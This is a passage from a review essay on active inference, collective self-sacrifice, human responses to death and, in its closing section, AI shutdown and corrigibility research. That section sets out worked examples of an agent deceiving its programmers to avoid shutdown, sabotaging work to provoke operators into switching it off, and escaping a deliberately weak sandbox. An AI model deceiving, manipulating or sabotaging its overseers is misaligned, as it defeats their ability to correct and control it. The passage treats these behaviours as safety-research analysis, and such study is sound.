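All the cells start with the same prior belief about which signals each type should detect. An internal cell expects signals from internal and active cells, but none from sensory cells. A sensory cell expects none from internal cells. An active cell expects signals from all three types. A Markov blanket requires these relations, so every cell in effect assumes that it is part of one.

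If a cell believes it is internal but detects a sensory cell's signal, it has made a prediction error. It can reduce the error by moving away or by revising its belief about its type, which also changes the signal it releases. In the simulation, the cells settled into a pattern with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues hadn't specified this layout or the number of cells of each type.

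A second simulation had sixteen groups of sixteen cells, and each cell also had beliefs about its group's role in a larger structure. To save computation, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. The groups formed a boundary of their own. The cells in the fully simulated group eventually agreed that their group was an active one, though some remained uncertain until the last step.

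These results depend heavily on the prior beliefs, which Palacios and colleagues describe as "carefully crafted". Changing how quickly the signals fade can alter the final arrangement, and cells that start too far from it may never form a bounded structure. Palacios and colleagues deny that every group of free-energy minimisers will organise itself this way. The cells built a larger agent because the researchers had given them a belief that implied one. In real cells, natural selection might supply such a belief.

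No cell dies in either simulation, but each one gives up the other types it could have become. This is closer to a choice than the sterility of Fields and Levin's body cells, because a cell settles on its type by inference from what it senses. It does so to lower its own free energy. The cell's model represents the group only as a structure in which the cell has a role, and the researchers calculate the group's total free energy afterwards.

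A modeller could presumably add a fourth type of cell that takes itself apart, as the cells between an embryo's fingers do. A cell that inferred it was of this type would destroy itself to make its predictions come true. This would be a case of an active inference agent bringing about its own dissolution for the sake of a larger structure, although the modeller would have written that self-destruction into the cell's prior beliefs.

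### Inferring a group's model from its behaviour

If a group is an agent, it should have a generative model of its own, but nobody writes that model directly. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating it as psychologists estimate a person's, by giving the group a task, recording what it observes and does, and finding the model that best explains the record.

Their task was a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gave the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. The group had a sensory member that passed on each outcome, between 4 and 100 internal members that voted for an arm, and an active member that pulled each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. Only the internal members were active inference agents, and they knew the odds from the start. Waade and colleagues arranged the members into a Markov blanket by hand,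 so the experiment doesn't address how such a boundary forms.

They estimated one number for the group, its action precision, which measures how consistently the group picks the action it considers best. They first tested the method on simulated behaviour and could recover known values between 0 and 1. Above 1, an agent picks the best arm so reliably that different values produce the same behaviour.

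When all the members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. When precision varied between members, the group's precision rose with their average, but less than proportionally. Waade and colleagues then made the active member always follow the most popular vote, and the group became much more precise than its members. For example, if each of 100 members independently votes for the best arm 60% of the time and splits its other votes equally among the other arms, a group that follows the most popular vote will choose the best arm almost every time.

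In the last experiment, the members preferred different outcomes, and the group's precision fell sharply. A group whose members strongly prefer different outcomes can therefore look like one agent that acts almost at random. This makes it hard to infer the members' preferences from the group's behavior, or the reverse. For example, an ant colony may behave as if it strongly prefers its own survival even if no ant in it has that preference.

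Each voter acts as if it were playing the machine alone. It has no representation of the group and no way to leave it or die, so it cannot sacrifice itself for the group. Waade and colleagues' method could still help biologists study real colonies. A biologist might estimate how strongly a colony prefers repelling intruders to keeping its workers, and compare this with a model of a single worker. But the method needs a clearly defined group boundary, and it is unclear whether ant colonies have one.

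*Active Inferants* (2021) simulates collective foraging by colonies of 10 to 70 ants in a T-shaped maze, where the food switches between the two arms every 500 steps. Each ant prefers places with more pheromone, a scent that ants deposit on their way home with food, and it can sense only the squares next to it. Colonies of every size repeatedly found the food.

Each ant has a decision model, but the colony doesn't. The simulated ants can't die either, but the example is useful because their preference serves the colony without referring to it. A bursting ant's preference about intruders might work the same way. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes how programmers can make one agent take account of another's expected free energy, but the simulated ants don't do this for one another or for the colony.

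### A flock that breaks up while its birds survive

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, looked for a group boundary that they had not built into their simulation. They simulated 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, each flying in one of four directions. Each bird infers its heading from those of its eight neighbours and prefers the neighbours to keep flying as they did before. Over time, neighbouring birds align.

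To find the flock's boundary, Maisto and colleagues counted how often each pair of birds flew in the same direction during a period. They treated the counts as the strengths of links in a network and calculated its Fiedler vector, which gives every bird a score. Tightly linked birds get similar scores, and the network's two main clusters end up at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers treated birds with scores near zero as the Markov blanket between the clusters.

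Suppose bird A sometimes flies with B, and B flies equally often with C, but A never flies with C. A, B and C score 0.71, 0 and −0.71, so B is the boundary between A and C. With more birds, a boundary bird counts as active if its links are mostly to the flock and as sensory if they are mostly to the outside.

This method finds a boundary too easily. Maisto and colleagues typically set the threshold so that the blanket contains the 10–20% of birds with scores nearest zero, so some birds will qualify even if there is no real flock. The boundary they illustrate covers the first six steps of a run, yet they describe the birds at step 5 as still close to a random arrangement. They also don't test for the statistical independence that a Markov blanket strictly requires.

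Maisto and colleagues then disturbed the birds with a predator. It appeared at a random place for one step, first at step 5 and again at step 35. Birds that sensed it became "stressed" for two steps and fled in random directions. Stress spread to their neighbours, and each bird then ignored danger for ten steps. In 468 usable runs, alignment kept rising briefly after the first attack before it fell. It fell sooner after the second attack, and by then a large flock had formed.

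Stress spread in the same way both times, so Maisto and colleagues suggest that information travels more efficiently through a large flock. A simpler explanation may be that the birds were still becoming aligned at step 5, which would have masked the disruption for a while. By step 35 they were much more aligned, so random flight would reduce their alignment at once.

The better evidence for collective knowledge comes from a second analysis, of 1,000 runs. Maisto and colleagues measured how much the headings of two birds reveal about which quarter of the grid the predator appeared in. They separated what each heading reveals by itself from what only the combination reveals. For comparison, someone who knows how only one of two tossed coins landed can't tell whether the coins match. Averaged over all pairs, single headings revealed almost nothing, while combinations revealed a significant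 amount about the second predator but not the first. An observer of the whole flock could use this information, but the simulation doesn't show that any bird, or the flock, uses it to escape.

The attack kills no birds, but it breaks up the flock by making them flee at random. This is the reverse of what happens when an ant bursts, because the parts survive and the larger agent may not. Each bird minimises its own free energy throughout, and nothing in the simulation makes it preserve the flock once its rule no longer leads it to do so. The birds don't choose to abandon the flock either, since the programmers decided that stressed birds would scatter.

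### An agent that prefers to starve

In at least one simulation, an active inference agent favours its own death, although it belongs to no group and its designers treated the behaviour as something to avoid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this agent with an occupancy agent on a grid where both had to find food to survive. The agent couldn't tell whether either food source was full without going there.

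The agent's expected free energy at each step includes that of all later steps, each weighted 1% less than the one before. A dead agent stays dead, so the programmer has to supply a total for being dead forever. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the preference for having no energy at one in a million, which is a surprise of 13.8 nats per step. The corresponding total over all steps, with the 1% discount, is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382 nats.

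They tried three values for this total:

- **At 0 nats**, being dead costs nothing. For inverse temperatures up to about 2.5, the agent ranked being nearly dead above being well fed, and was in their words "rewarded for starving". At low inverse temperatures it also moved almost at random, however hungry it was.
- **At 100 nats**, the agent no longer sought death. It explored when it had plenty of energy and became more careful as its energy ran down. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used this value for their main results, although it implies a preference of 0.37 for being dead.
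- **At 1,382 nats**, the agent lived far longer but kept to a small part of the grid, and it behaved almost deterministically when its energy was low.

The first result probably occurs because staying alive exposes the agent to ambiguity. Away from the food, its observations don't reveal whether there is any, and each step spent there adds to its expected free energy. Death ends these additions, as stopping did for the three-step agent whose programmer counted nothing after the end.

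At high inverse temperatures, the terminal cost had little effect on behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that when an agent always takes the best action, its choice depends only on how its actions' scores compare, and that the terminal cost shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount. They report lifespans only for the value of 100 nats, so we don't know how much sooner the self-destructive agent died.

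Kiefer locates an active inference agent's "survival instinct" in its preference distribution. Here the model still included a low preference for having no energy, but setting one other number to zero was enough to override it. The agent therefore prefers dissolution, but its death benefits nothing else, and nobody asked it to stop.

We can use the same arithmetic to see what a simulated ant would need in order to choose to die for its nest. Suppose the ant again has a preference of 0.9 for a trapped intruder and 0.1 for a free one, but now weights later steps as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent does. Living with a free intruder indefinitely then carries a total penalty of 230 nats. If the penalty for being dead is 100 nats and nothing else counts after death, the ant will do better to burst, even if its glands are empty and the intruder will stay free, because death ends the penalty for the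 free intruder.

Suppose the ant's model still includes what happens to the intruder after the ant has died. A burst that traps the intruder carries a total penalty of 110.5 nats, while a useless one carries 330. The ant should then burst only when doing so traps the intruder. If the penalty for being dead is 1,382 nats instead, it shouldn't burst at all. A researcher who saw only ants with full glands couldn't tell whether an ant dies to stop the intruder or to escape it.

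## Evidence from people: risk, sacrifice and the thought of one's own death

Unlike an ant that bursts, people can tell researchers what they expected to happen, what they wanted and whether they thought they would die. Their answers may be incomplete or mistaken, and many people who gave up their lives left none. Even so, human evidence can separate some explanations that we can't tell apart in ants.

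### People who seek danger

Some people try dangerous stunts without any training, such as doing acrobatics on a balcony railing because they saw someone do it online. They aren't hungry or under attack, and most people don't behave this way. They look like a counterexample to the free-energy principle if it implies that organisms avoid surprises and so last longer. In one respect they are harder to explain than exploding ants, because their stunts have no obvious biological benefit, even to relatives.

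The objection doesn't affect the descriptive reading of the principle. But active inference is supposed to be a general account of action, so it should still be able to explain daredevils.

A similar puzzle, the dark-room problem, is that an animal could seemingly minimise surprise by staying in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Advocates reply that such a room would be very surprising to an animal whose model predicts light, food and company. Likewise, a quiet evening might be surprising to someone whose model predicts an exciting life. This explains daredevils only if we can say why their models differ from other people's, and the suggestions so far are tentative.

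One suggestion is that daredevils misjudge the danger. Someone who learns about a stunt from a video sees and hears it but gets no signals from their own body, such as pain or a racing heart. Cheering onlookers also make the stunt look more enjoyable than it is.

Suppose a young man has a preference of 0.8 for being thrilled and unhurt, 0.19 for being bored and unhurt, and 0.01 for being badly hurt or killed. If we ignore information for now, the expected free energy is 1.661 nats for staying at home bored and 0.442 nats for a stunt that he thinks has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, so he prefers the stunt. If the real risk is 50%, the stunt's correct figure is 2.414 nats, and he would have stayed at home if he had known.

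This can't explain why anyone would knowingly accept death, because it depends on the person being wrong about the danger. The example also shows that people can take mortal risks without making any mistake. With these preferences, the young man would attempt any stunt with a risk below 33%, even if he knew the risk exactly.

Curiosity could make the young man accept more risk. A motorcyclist who comes to a canyon may want to know whether he can jump it. An engineer could calculate whether the jump is possible, but the calculation would leave out this rider's nerve and skill, so the rider would learn most by trying. If the young man's stunt would similarly settle whether he can do it, the information is worth up to 0.693 nats, and the highest risk he will accept rises to about 49%. This estimate is generous because it includes what he would learn from a failure that might kill him.

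Curiosity might explain why someone knowingly accepts a high risk of death, but it can't explain why someone accepts certain death, because a person who is certain of the outcome has nothing to learn from it.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may explain why some people take increasing risks. If a person's dopamine system is underactive, ordinary pleasures feel less rewarding and the person may look for stronger ones. A roller coaster that was thrilling at first becomes dull after several rides. As long as the rider's model still predicts a thrill, each dull ride produces a prediction error. The rider can correct the error by ceasing to expect a thrill or by finding a more frightening ride. A rider who looks for a more frightening ride may know exactly how dangerous it is, and may even be attracted by the danger, without being attracted by death.

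None of these explanations covers a soldier who volunteers for a mission that she is sure will kill her. She isn't mistaken about the danger, she won't learn anything by dying, and she may not enjoy risk. In the young man's case, certain death would have an expected free energy of 4.605 nats, far worse than boredom. For the soldier to prefer her mission, it must achieve something she values more than surviving, such as saving her comrades. Active inference can represent this preference in the same way as an ant's preference for a trapped intruder, but that doesn't explain how she came to have it.

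### Whether evolution could favour suicide

The psychologist Denys de Catanzaro proposed an evolutionary origin for one such preference. According to his altruistic suicide hypothesis, which Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich (2013) review in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide*, natural selection could weaken self-preservation in people whose survival reduces their relatives' reproduction. It applies to humans the logic of kin selection that explains self-sacrifice in ants. De Catanzaro's formula has two parts:

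- the person's own remaining reproductive potential over their expected natural lifetime, plus
- the effect of the person's continued life on the remaining reproductive potential of each relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related and added up over all relatives.

The total measures how much the person can still influence the spread of genes like their own, not what their life is worth. It can be negative only if the person is unlikely to have more children and also, on balance, makes it harder for relatives to have them. A grandmother who helps her daughter raise a larger family has a positive total even though she can't have more children.

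Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Aubin and colleagues report that people who feel they are a burden on their family are more likely to think about suicide, and that some people describe suicide as a sacrifice for their relatives. Historically, the risk of suicide rose with age. Accounts from the past also describe old or very ill Inuit who died during famines, typically at their own request, though it is hard to tell how freely they chose.

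The evidence against it is stronger. In the 1970s, suicide became increasingly common among young adults in some high-income countries, and Aubin and colleagues doubt that a healthy adolescent's death helps relatives reproduce. In modern welfare states, society shares the cost of caring for ill people, so their families would gain little from their deaths. Most importantly, the vast majority of people who die by suicide have a mental disorder. Depression biases people towards negative information about themselves, which can make them greatly overestimate the burden they place on others.

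This bias also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires people to respond to a real burden on their relatives, but the studies measured how much of a burden people felt they were. If depression causes both the feeling and the suicidal thoughts, the two will be correlated even if no relative would benefit. Aubin and colleagues conclude that many suicides are probably by-products of evolved mechanisms that have gone wrong, and describe most of the evolutionary explanations they review as largely speculative.

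In active inference terms, a depressed person who believes their family would be better off without them may have made a false inference. Their preferences may be the same as those of anyone who loves their family. Like a daredevil who underestimates a risk, they might rank the options differently if the belief were corrected, and the belief can change as the depression lifts. A suicide based on this belief is therefore poor evidence of a settled preference for dissolution. Suicide attempts are also ambiguous evidence. Most are not fatal, and one hypothesis in the review treats them as costly signals of a need for help, in which case the person wants their life to change.

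Aubin and colleagues distinguish martyrdom, or dying for a cause, from the altruistic suicide hypothesis. Researchers mostly attribute martyrdom to a moral commitment to a group's sacred values rather than to rewards for the martyr's family. A martyr may fully expect to die, but many also expect an afterlife. Those who do have accepted that their body will die, but not that they will stop existing.

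### Brain responses to death and one's own face

In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a dying man has always agreed that Caius is mortal because all men are mortal, but can't believe the same reasoning applies to him. Bengtson, Nordin and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *Minding mortality*, a review of brain-imaging research on death.

Dor-Ziderman, Lutz and Goldstein (2019), in *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat*, looked for something similar in the brain's automatic predictions. They tested 24 people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Each trial began with a word that stayed on the screen and was either about death or merely unpleasant. Below it, a face, either the volunteer's own or a stranger's, appeared three to six times in a row and then changed to a blend of the two.

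When a repeated image changes, the brain's activity typically changes too, which suggests that it had predicted another repetition. Here this mismatch response came about a quarter of a second after the blended face. When the word was unpleasant but not about death, the researchers found the response for both faces. When the word was about death, they found it for the stranger's face but couldn't detect it for the volunteer's own.

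To measure this pattern, the researchers subtracted the response for death words with the volunteer's own face from the response for death words with the stranger's face. A large difference counts as "death denial", which they define as a prior belief that death happens to other people. Volunteers with a larger difference also took longer to answer questions about their fear of death, after the researchers adjusted for response times to questions about dental pain. In Live Science's *Your Brain 'Shields' Itself from the Existential Threat of Death*, Dor-Ziderman says that people don't update their predictions to account for the reality of their own deaths.

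That is a lot to infer from a missing response. The volunteers presumably knew that they would die, and the task didn't ask them about it. But some simpler explanations don't fit the results. The death words and the unpleasant words were equally negative, arousing, long and common. In a later study with the same task, volunteers also had to press a button whenever a face wore sunglasses. They did this equally well in all conditions, so they weren't simply looking away from their own faces.

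#### Meditators and ayahuasca users

Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, gave the task to 38 experienced meditators. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that meditation is associated with less defensiveness about death. The meditators did produce a mismatch response when a death word accompanied their own face. Their responses were stronger for their own face than for the stranger's, whichever kind of word appeared. The researchers interpret this pattern as acceptance of death. Meditators who showed it more strongly reported greater well-being and more positive experiences of the self dissolving during meditation.

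They then expected to find the same pattern in long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon that often makes people feel that their self has dissolved. In *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025) tested 50 people who had taken it at least eight times, and 58 times on average. Like the original 24 volunteers, the users showed no clear response to the combination of death words and their own face. The estimated effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.47), so they may have had a small response.

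On a questionnaire, however, the ayahuasca users reported less fear of death than the original volunteers or the meditators. *Embracing change* (David, Berkovich-Ohana and Dor-Ziderman, 2025) links differences in how users and non-users deal with death to the acceptance of impermanence, the idea that nothing lasts. If the questionnaire and the brain measure are valid, a person can sincerely report little fear of death while their automatic responses still keep death and the self apart.

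It is unclear how valid the brain measure is. Among the ayahuasca users, it didn't correlate with any of three measures of fear or anxiety about death, including the response times that had correlated with it in 2019. Users with a stronger denial pattern reported less acceptance of death, as the researchers' interpretation predicts. They also reported greater satisfaction with life, but neither correlation remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

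A larger problem comes from another 50 people who didn't meditate. *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*, a summary of the wider project, reports that their denial defences "collapsed" because of the prolonged threat of Covid-19. The pandemic may well have changed how people responded to death, but without a comparison group unaffected by it, we can't rule out that the original result failed to replicate. The ayahuasca study compared its users with the original 24 volunteers. Comparing them with these 50 people instead would have made the similarity look much weaker.

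The studies also don't show that meditation caused the difference, because people who are unusually calm about death may be more likely to take up meditation and stay with it. Some short experiments support a causal effect. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* describes earlier work in which a brief meditation exercise stopped reminders of death from making people defend their worldview more strongly. But a change in attitude after a reminder is little evidence of whether someone would accept dying.

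"Acceptance" may also be the wrong word for the meditators' response. On a scale from −100 (certain that consciousness ends at death) to 100 (certain that it continues), their median answer was 80, and the ayahuasca users' was 90. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues point out that belief in an afterlife therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups. But most of the meditators had not accepted their own annihilation, because they didn't expect it.

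#### Other evidence from brain imaging

Bengtson and colleagues reviewed seven studies, with 204 participants in total, that compared responses to death-related and other unpleasant words or sentences. In five of the six studies that compared these responses in the same people, death-related material produced less activity than other unpleasant material in the insula, a region involved in the sense of self and in responding to threats. In three studies, activity was also lower than for neutral material.

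Other researchers have suggested that insula activity is lower because people cope by suppressing thoughts about themselves. Bengtson and colleagues suggest instead that death doesn't trigger the insula's usual assessment of threats. If so, people needn't be suppressing anything. Their brains might have no ordinary way of handling a threat that nobody has experienced and then learned from.

The average age of the participants in these studies was 22, so the findings may not apply to people who are close to death. *Brain Activation during Thoughts of One's Own Death* studied older adults and found increased activity in an area involved in planning movement specifically when they thought about their own death. It interprets this as a sign that they were inhibiting such thoughts. Its participants also did not have to choose between living and dying.

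### Losing the sense of self

Meditators and people who take psychedelics sometimes report experiences with no self in them. *Attenuating oneself* (Limanowski and Friston, 2020) explains such experiences within active inference. Its account suggests that they are neither a rehearsal for death nor a sign that an agent can stop seeking evidence for its own existence.

The explanation depends on precision, the confidence that an agent places in a piece of evidence. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a volunteer's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber hand, until the volunteer begins to feel that the rubber hand is their own. The volunteer has two conflicting sources of evidence about where their hand is. If *x* is the position that each source suggests and π is its precision, the best estimate in a simple model is

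$$\hat{x} = \frac{\pi_{\text{seen}}\,x_{\text{seen}} + \pi_{\text{felt}}\,x_{\text{felt}}}{\pi_{\text{seen}} + \pi_{\text{felt}}}$$

Suppose the rubber hand is at 0 centimetres and the real hand is at 15. If the volunteer trusts vision and the nerves in the real hand equally, they will judge their hand to be at 7.5 centimetres. If they give vision nine times as much precision, they will judge it to be at 1.5 centimetres. The nerves still signal the hand's real position, but those signals have little effect on what the volunteer experiences.

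Limanowski and Friston hold that people do something similar whenever they move. Someone about to raise an arm predicts the sensations of a rising arm, while signals from the muscles indicate that the arm is still. To start moving, the person has to briefly reduce the precision of those signals. A "selfless" experience might occur when the same kind of reduction affects much more of the evidence for being a self. They call this self-attenuation.

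They also consider "self-flattening", in which the agent's model no longer reaches far into the past or future. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because flattening should make people less conscious in general and leave them with poor memories of the experience. Some people instead describe selfless experiences as vivid. No experiment has tested the two proposed mechanisms against each other.

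On this account, a selfless experience occurs when two self-models that normally match no longer do. The felt self-model is the conscious sense of being somebody, while the computational self-model is what the agent uses to work out what it can control. During a selfless experience, the computational model keeps running and at a minimum still directs attention. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, for example, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self and interviewed them about the experience. To follow that instruction, the meditators had to keep controlling their attention, and their bodies went on breathing and regulating their temperature throughout.

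Losing the sense of self is therefore different from accepting bodily death. A meditator can lose the sense of self for a few minutes while expecting to get up afterwards, and would presumably leave the room if a fire broke out. A soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission needs a clear sense of self, because she has to understand that she is the one who will die.

The ayahuasca study gives some support to this distinction. Users rated their most intense experience of ego dissolution at 83 out of 100 on average, but the strength of these experiences didn't predict how their brains responded to death and their own faces.

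Limanowski and Friston think permanent self-attenuation would probably kill the agent. It would no longer have a realistic idea of its own condition, so it couldn't act properly. The agent would die because it had lost the information it needed to stay alive, not because it preferred to die.

### Freud's death drive

Sigmund Freud proposed in 1920 that every living thing has a drive to return to an inorganic state. If that were true, every organism would have a preference for dissolution, and we would need to explain why organisms live as long as they do. Many psychoanalysts now reject the idea. Mellor (2026), in *A matter of psychic life and death*, tries to defend part of it using the free-energy principle.

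Mellor uses the psychoanalytic terms "binding" for minimising free energy and "unbinding" for dismantling a generative model that no longer fits. A healthy mind needs both, since it has to form beliefs and give up those that fail. Mellor suggests that what Freud called the death drive is a breakdown in the alternation between the two, which trauma can cause by producing more surprise than the mind can handle.

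Mellor illustrates this with two published accounts of psychosis. In her memoir of schizophrenia, Elyn Saks describes feeling as a child that she was dissolving like a sandcastle, which Mellor interprets as a mind stuck in unbinding. He interprets Freud's case study of Daniel Paul Schreber, who believed that he was in direct contact with God, as showing a mind stuck in binding, connecting everything to everything else.

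The proposal is hard to test because it covers minds that fragment, make too many connections or alternate between the two, and Mellor doesn't say how to measure binding or unbinding in a patient. His two illustrations were chosen to fit the theory, so they can't show that it is right. Mellor anticipates the criticism that he has only put old ideas into new words. He replies that the free-energy principle describes more sharply what psychosis threatens, which is the ability to form, test and update models. That description may be useful to therapists, but they could give it without mentioning a death drive.

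Mellor reinterprets Freud's drive toward death as a mind's failure to revise its model, so it no longer involves a preference for one's own end. Neither Saks's feeling of dissolving nor Schreber's delusions is evidence of a wish to die.

### When the self-model, preferences and body disagree

Bengtson and colleagues mention old and terminally ill people who seem ready, or even eager, to die. These people are probably the closest human equivalent to an agent that accepts its own dissolution, and they show why acceptance isn't a single state. A patient who has calmly refused further treatment will still shiver in a cold room. Limanowski and Friston note that reflexes and bodily regulation don't depend on the deep inference that people use to plan. The patient's plans can therefore include dying soon while the body keeps working to stay alive.

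The patient can still sincerely accept death despite the shivering, because a shiver involves no foresight and so doesn't count as resisting death. Likewise, a calm body doesn't prove acceptance, since someone who is asleep or sedated may have wanted very much to live.

A preference can also change without the rest of the animal changing. Aubin and colleagues describe rats infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which can complete its life cycle only in cats. Infected rats are attracted to the smell of cats, which makes them more likely to be eaten, although their other fears seem unchanged. The infection doesn't appear to give them a general wish to die or to stop their bodies from regulating themselves.

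To find out whether a particular person has accepted death, researchers would need to know what the person expects death to be, whether they would prevent it if they could, and how their brain and body automatically respond to the prospect. The brain-recording studies measured automatic responses and asked about fear and belief, but they didn't offer anyone a choice. Accounts of soldiers and martyrs describe choices, but they usually don't record what the person expected in the final moments.

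## Building acceptance of shutdown into an agent's preferences

Engineers could influence a machine's preferences about being switched off by making those preferences change when a shutdown request arrives, making shutdown the machine's goal, leaving it uncertain about what people want, or giving it no preference about how long it runs. Researchers developed these designs for agents that maximise expected utility or reward, so any account of how they would work in an active inference agent is an extrapolation.

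### Preferences that change with the request

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to interfere.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study this idea in a simple model. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets utility from its ordinary goal. If they do, it gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down and less for anything else.

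The fixed amount the agent gets for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 units from its ordinary goal and a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By deceiving them, it can cut that chance to 10%, but it will then get only 9 units if they don't press. If shutting down is worth 5 units, the agent can expect 7.5 units from honesty and 8.6 from deception. Deception gives the higher expected value whenever shutting down is worth less than 7.75 units. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, again getting only 9 units if they don't press, it will do so whenever shutting down is worth more than 10.25 units.

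Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist for any manipulative action of this kind. An agent that gains too much from shutdown may be more dangerous than one that gains too little, because if it can't press the button itself, it might do harm to persuade its programmers to press it. In the example, the programmers should set the value at 10, which makes the agent indifferent. The value can be somewhat off because manipulation also loses the agent something, but if that loss is only 0.1 units, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

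Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of penalizing deception, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" does not cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

One problem with indifference is that it gives an agent no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, or to tell its programmers something that would make them want to press it. LessWrong's page on *utility indifference* describes a version that automatically sets the compensation to the best the agent could expect from its ordinary goal minus the best it could expect from its shutdown goal. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argued that this version is flawed. The subtraction is suspicious because an agent might be able to increase its compensation by making the shutdown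 goal harder to achieve.

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They knew of no method that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that can be applied to any goal. The paper reports that the method meets every condition except the one about successors, which an extension addresses.

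The three-step active inference agent, whose preferences reversed after a shutdown request, was indifferent in the same sense until working also gave it information. When each step of work provided 0.2 nats of information, preventing the request scored −0.284 nats, where lower is better. Complying can't score below 0, even with a preference of 1 for being off.

The designer could restore the tie by lowering the preference for working before a request from 0.9 to about 0.74. This would also cut the odds against the agent stopping without a request from about 1,300:1 to 40:1. Alternatively, the designer could add compensation to the score separately from the preference distribution. Both methods require the designer to know in advance how much the agent will learn.

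### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI a single final goal: to be shut down. To make it useful, its designers put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once it has done enough work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would hack the safe and shut itself down.

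*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea using two sandboxes (isolated computing environments), one inside the other. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability should be able to escape the inner one and reach an off switch. For instance, they could set puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating a real person, so that an AI capable of manipulation would solve them first. An AI that can't reach the switch pursues a secondary goal, such as being helpful.

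A shutdown goal has an advantage over most others because an AI that has shut down can't keep using resources to check whether it succeeded. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep checking, since it can never be completely certain that it has made them. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI can hardly believe by mistake that it no longer exists.

An active inference agent might have preferences of 0.9 for being off, 0.09 for being on and doing its task, and 0.01 for being on and not doing it. If it can't reach the off switch for three steps, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of working over being idle. If it can reach the switch, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of shutting down at once over working.

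Rewards that are negative everywhere except at shutdown can also lead an agent to accept shutdown, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes. An active inference agent is already close to this case if its programmer leaves everything after shutdown out of its objective.

#### Provoking the operators

The agent can also reach its goal by making people want to switch it off. Suppose its operators will switch it off after one step if it sabotages their work, but leave it on for all three steps if it does its task. Sabotage then has an expected free energy of 4.816 nats, compared with 7.224 for doing the task, so the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of sabotage.

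Operators could remove this incentive by offering to switch the agent off after one step of good work, which would make working 9 times as probable as sabotage. Goldstein and Robinson suggest punishing misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", in which the operators reduce the AI's computing power until it can do almost nothing but is still on. They accept that operators won't think of everything, but argue that the failures will be safe. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures instead, its operators can switch it off and improve the next version. This works when the harm is small, but not if the AI's first attempt to provoke them into switching it off is a disaster.

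Conitzer lists other ways the plan could go wrong. An AI might delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make sure the attempt succeeds, or create other AIs to check that it has really stopped. If its attempts to shut down fail for years, people may come to depend on it before one succeeds.

Conitzer also gives an informal proof that people would never build a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

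- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with abilities between those two levels before building anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and shuts itself down.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one concerns people, and developers might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

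Curiosity could also interfere with the third assumption. Conitzer cites experiments in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in video games even though death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar. An active inference agent with the preferences above would put off shutting down if it gained more than 2.3 nats of information per step by working.

#### Collecting steps towards shutdown

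Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. A reward learned from people's choices is riskier, because people choose things partly as means to other ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how a common way of learning rewards can reward these means as if they were ends. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to cross a ladder and get a key to complete a level. The learned reward made the ladder valuable in itself, so the agent stayed on the top rung instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game and the rewards.

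The paper proves, for an environment with three states, that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour when the agent can rarely reach its real goal but can easily stay at an intermediate step. Shutdown fits this description, so an agent that learned its preferences in this way might keep preparing to stop and never do so. The paper argues for this claim about shutdown but does not test it.

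### Uncertainty about what people want

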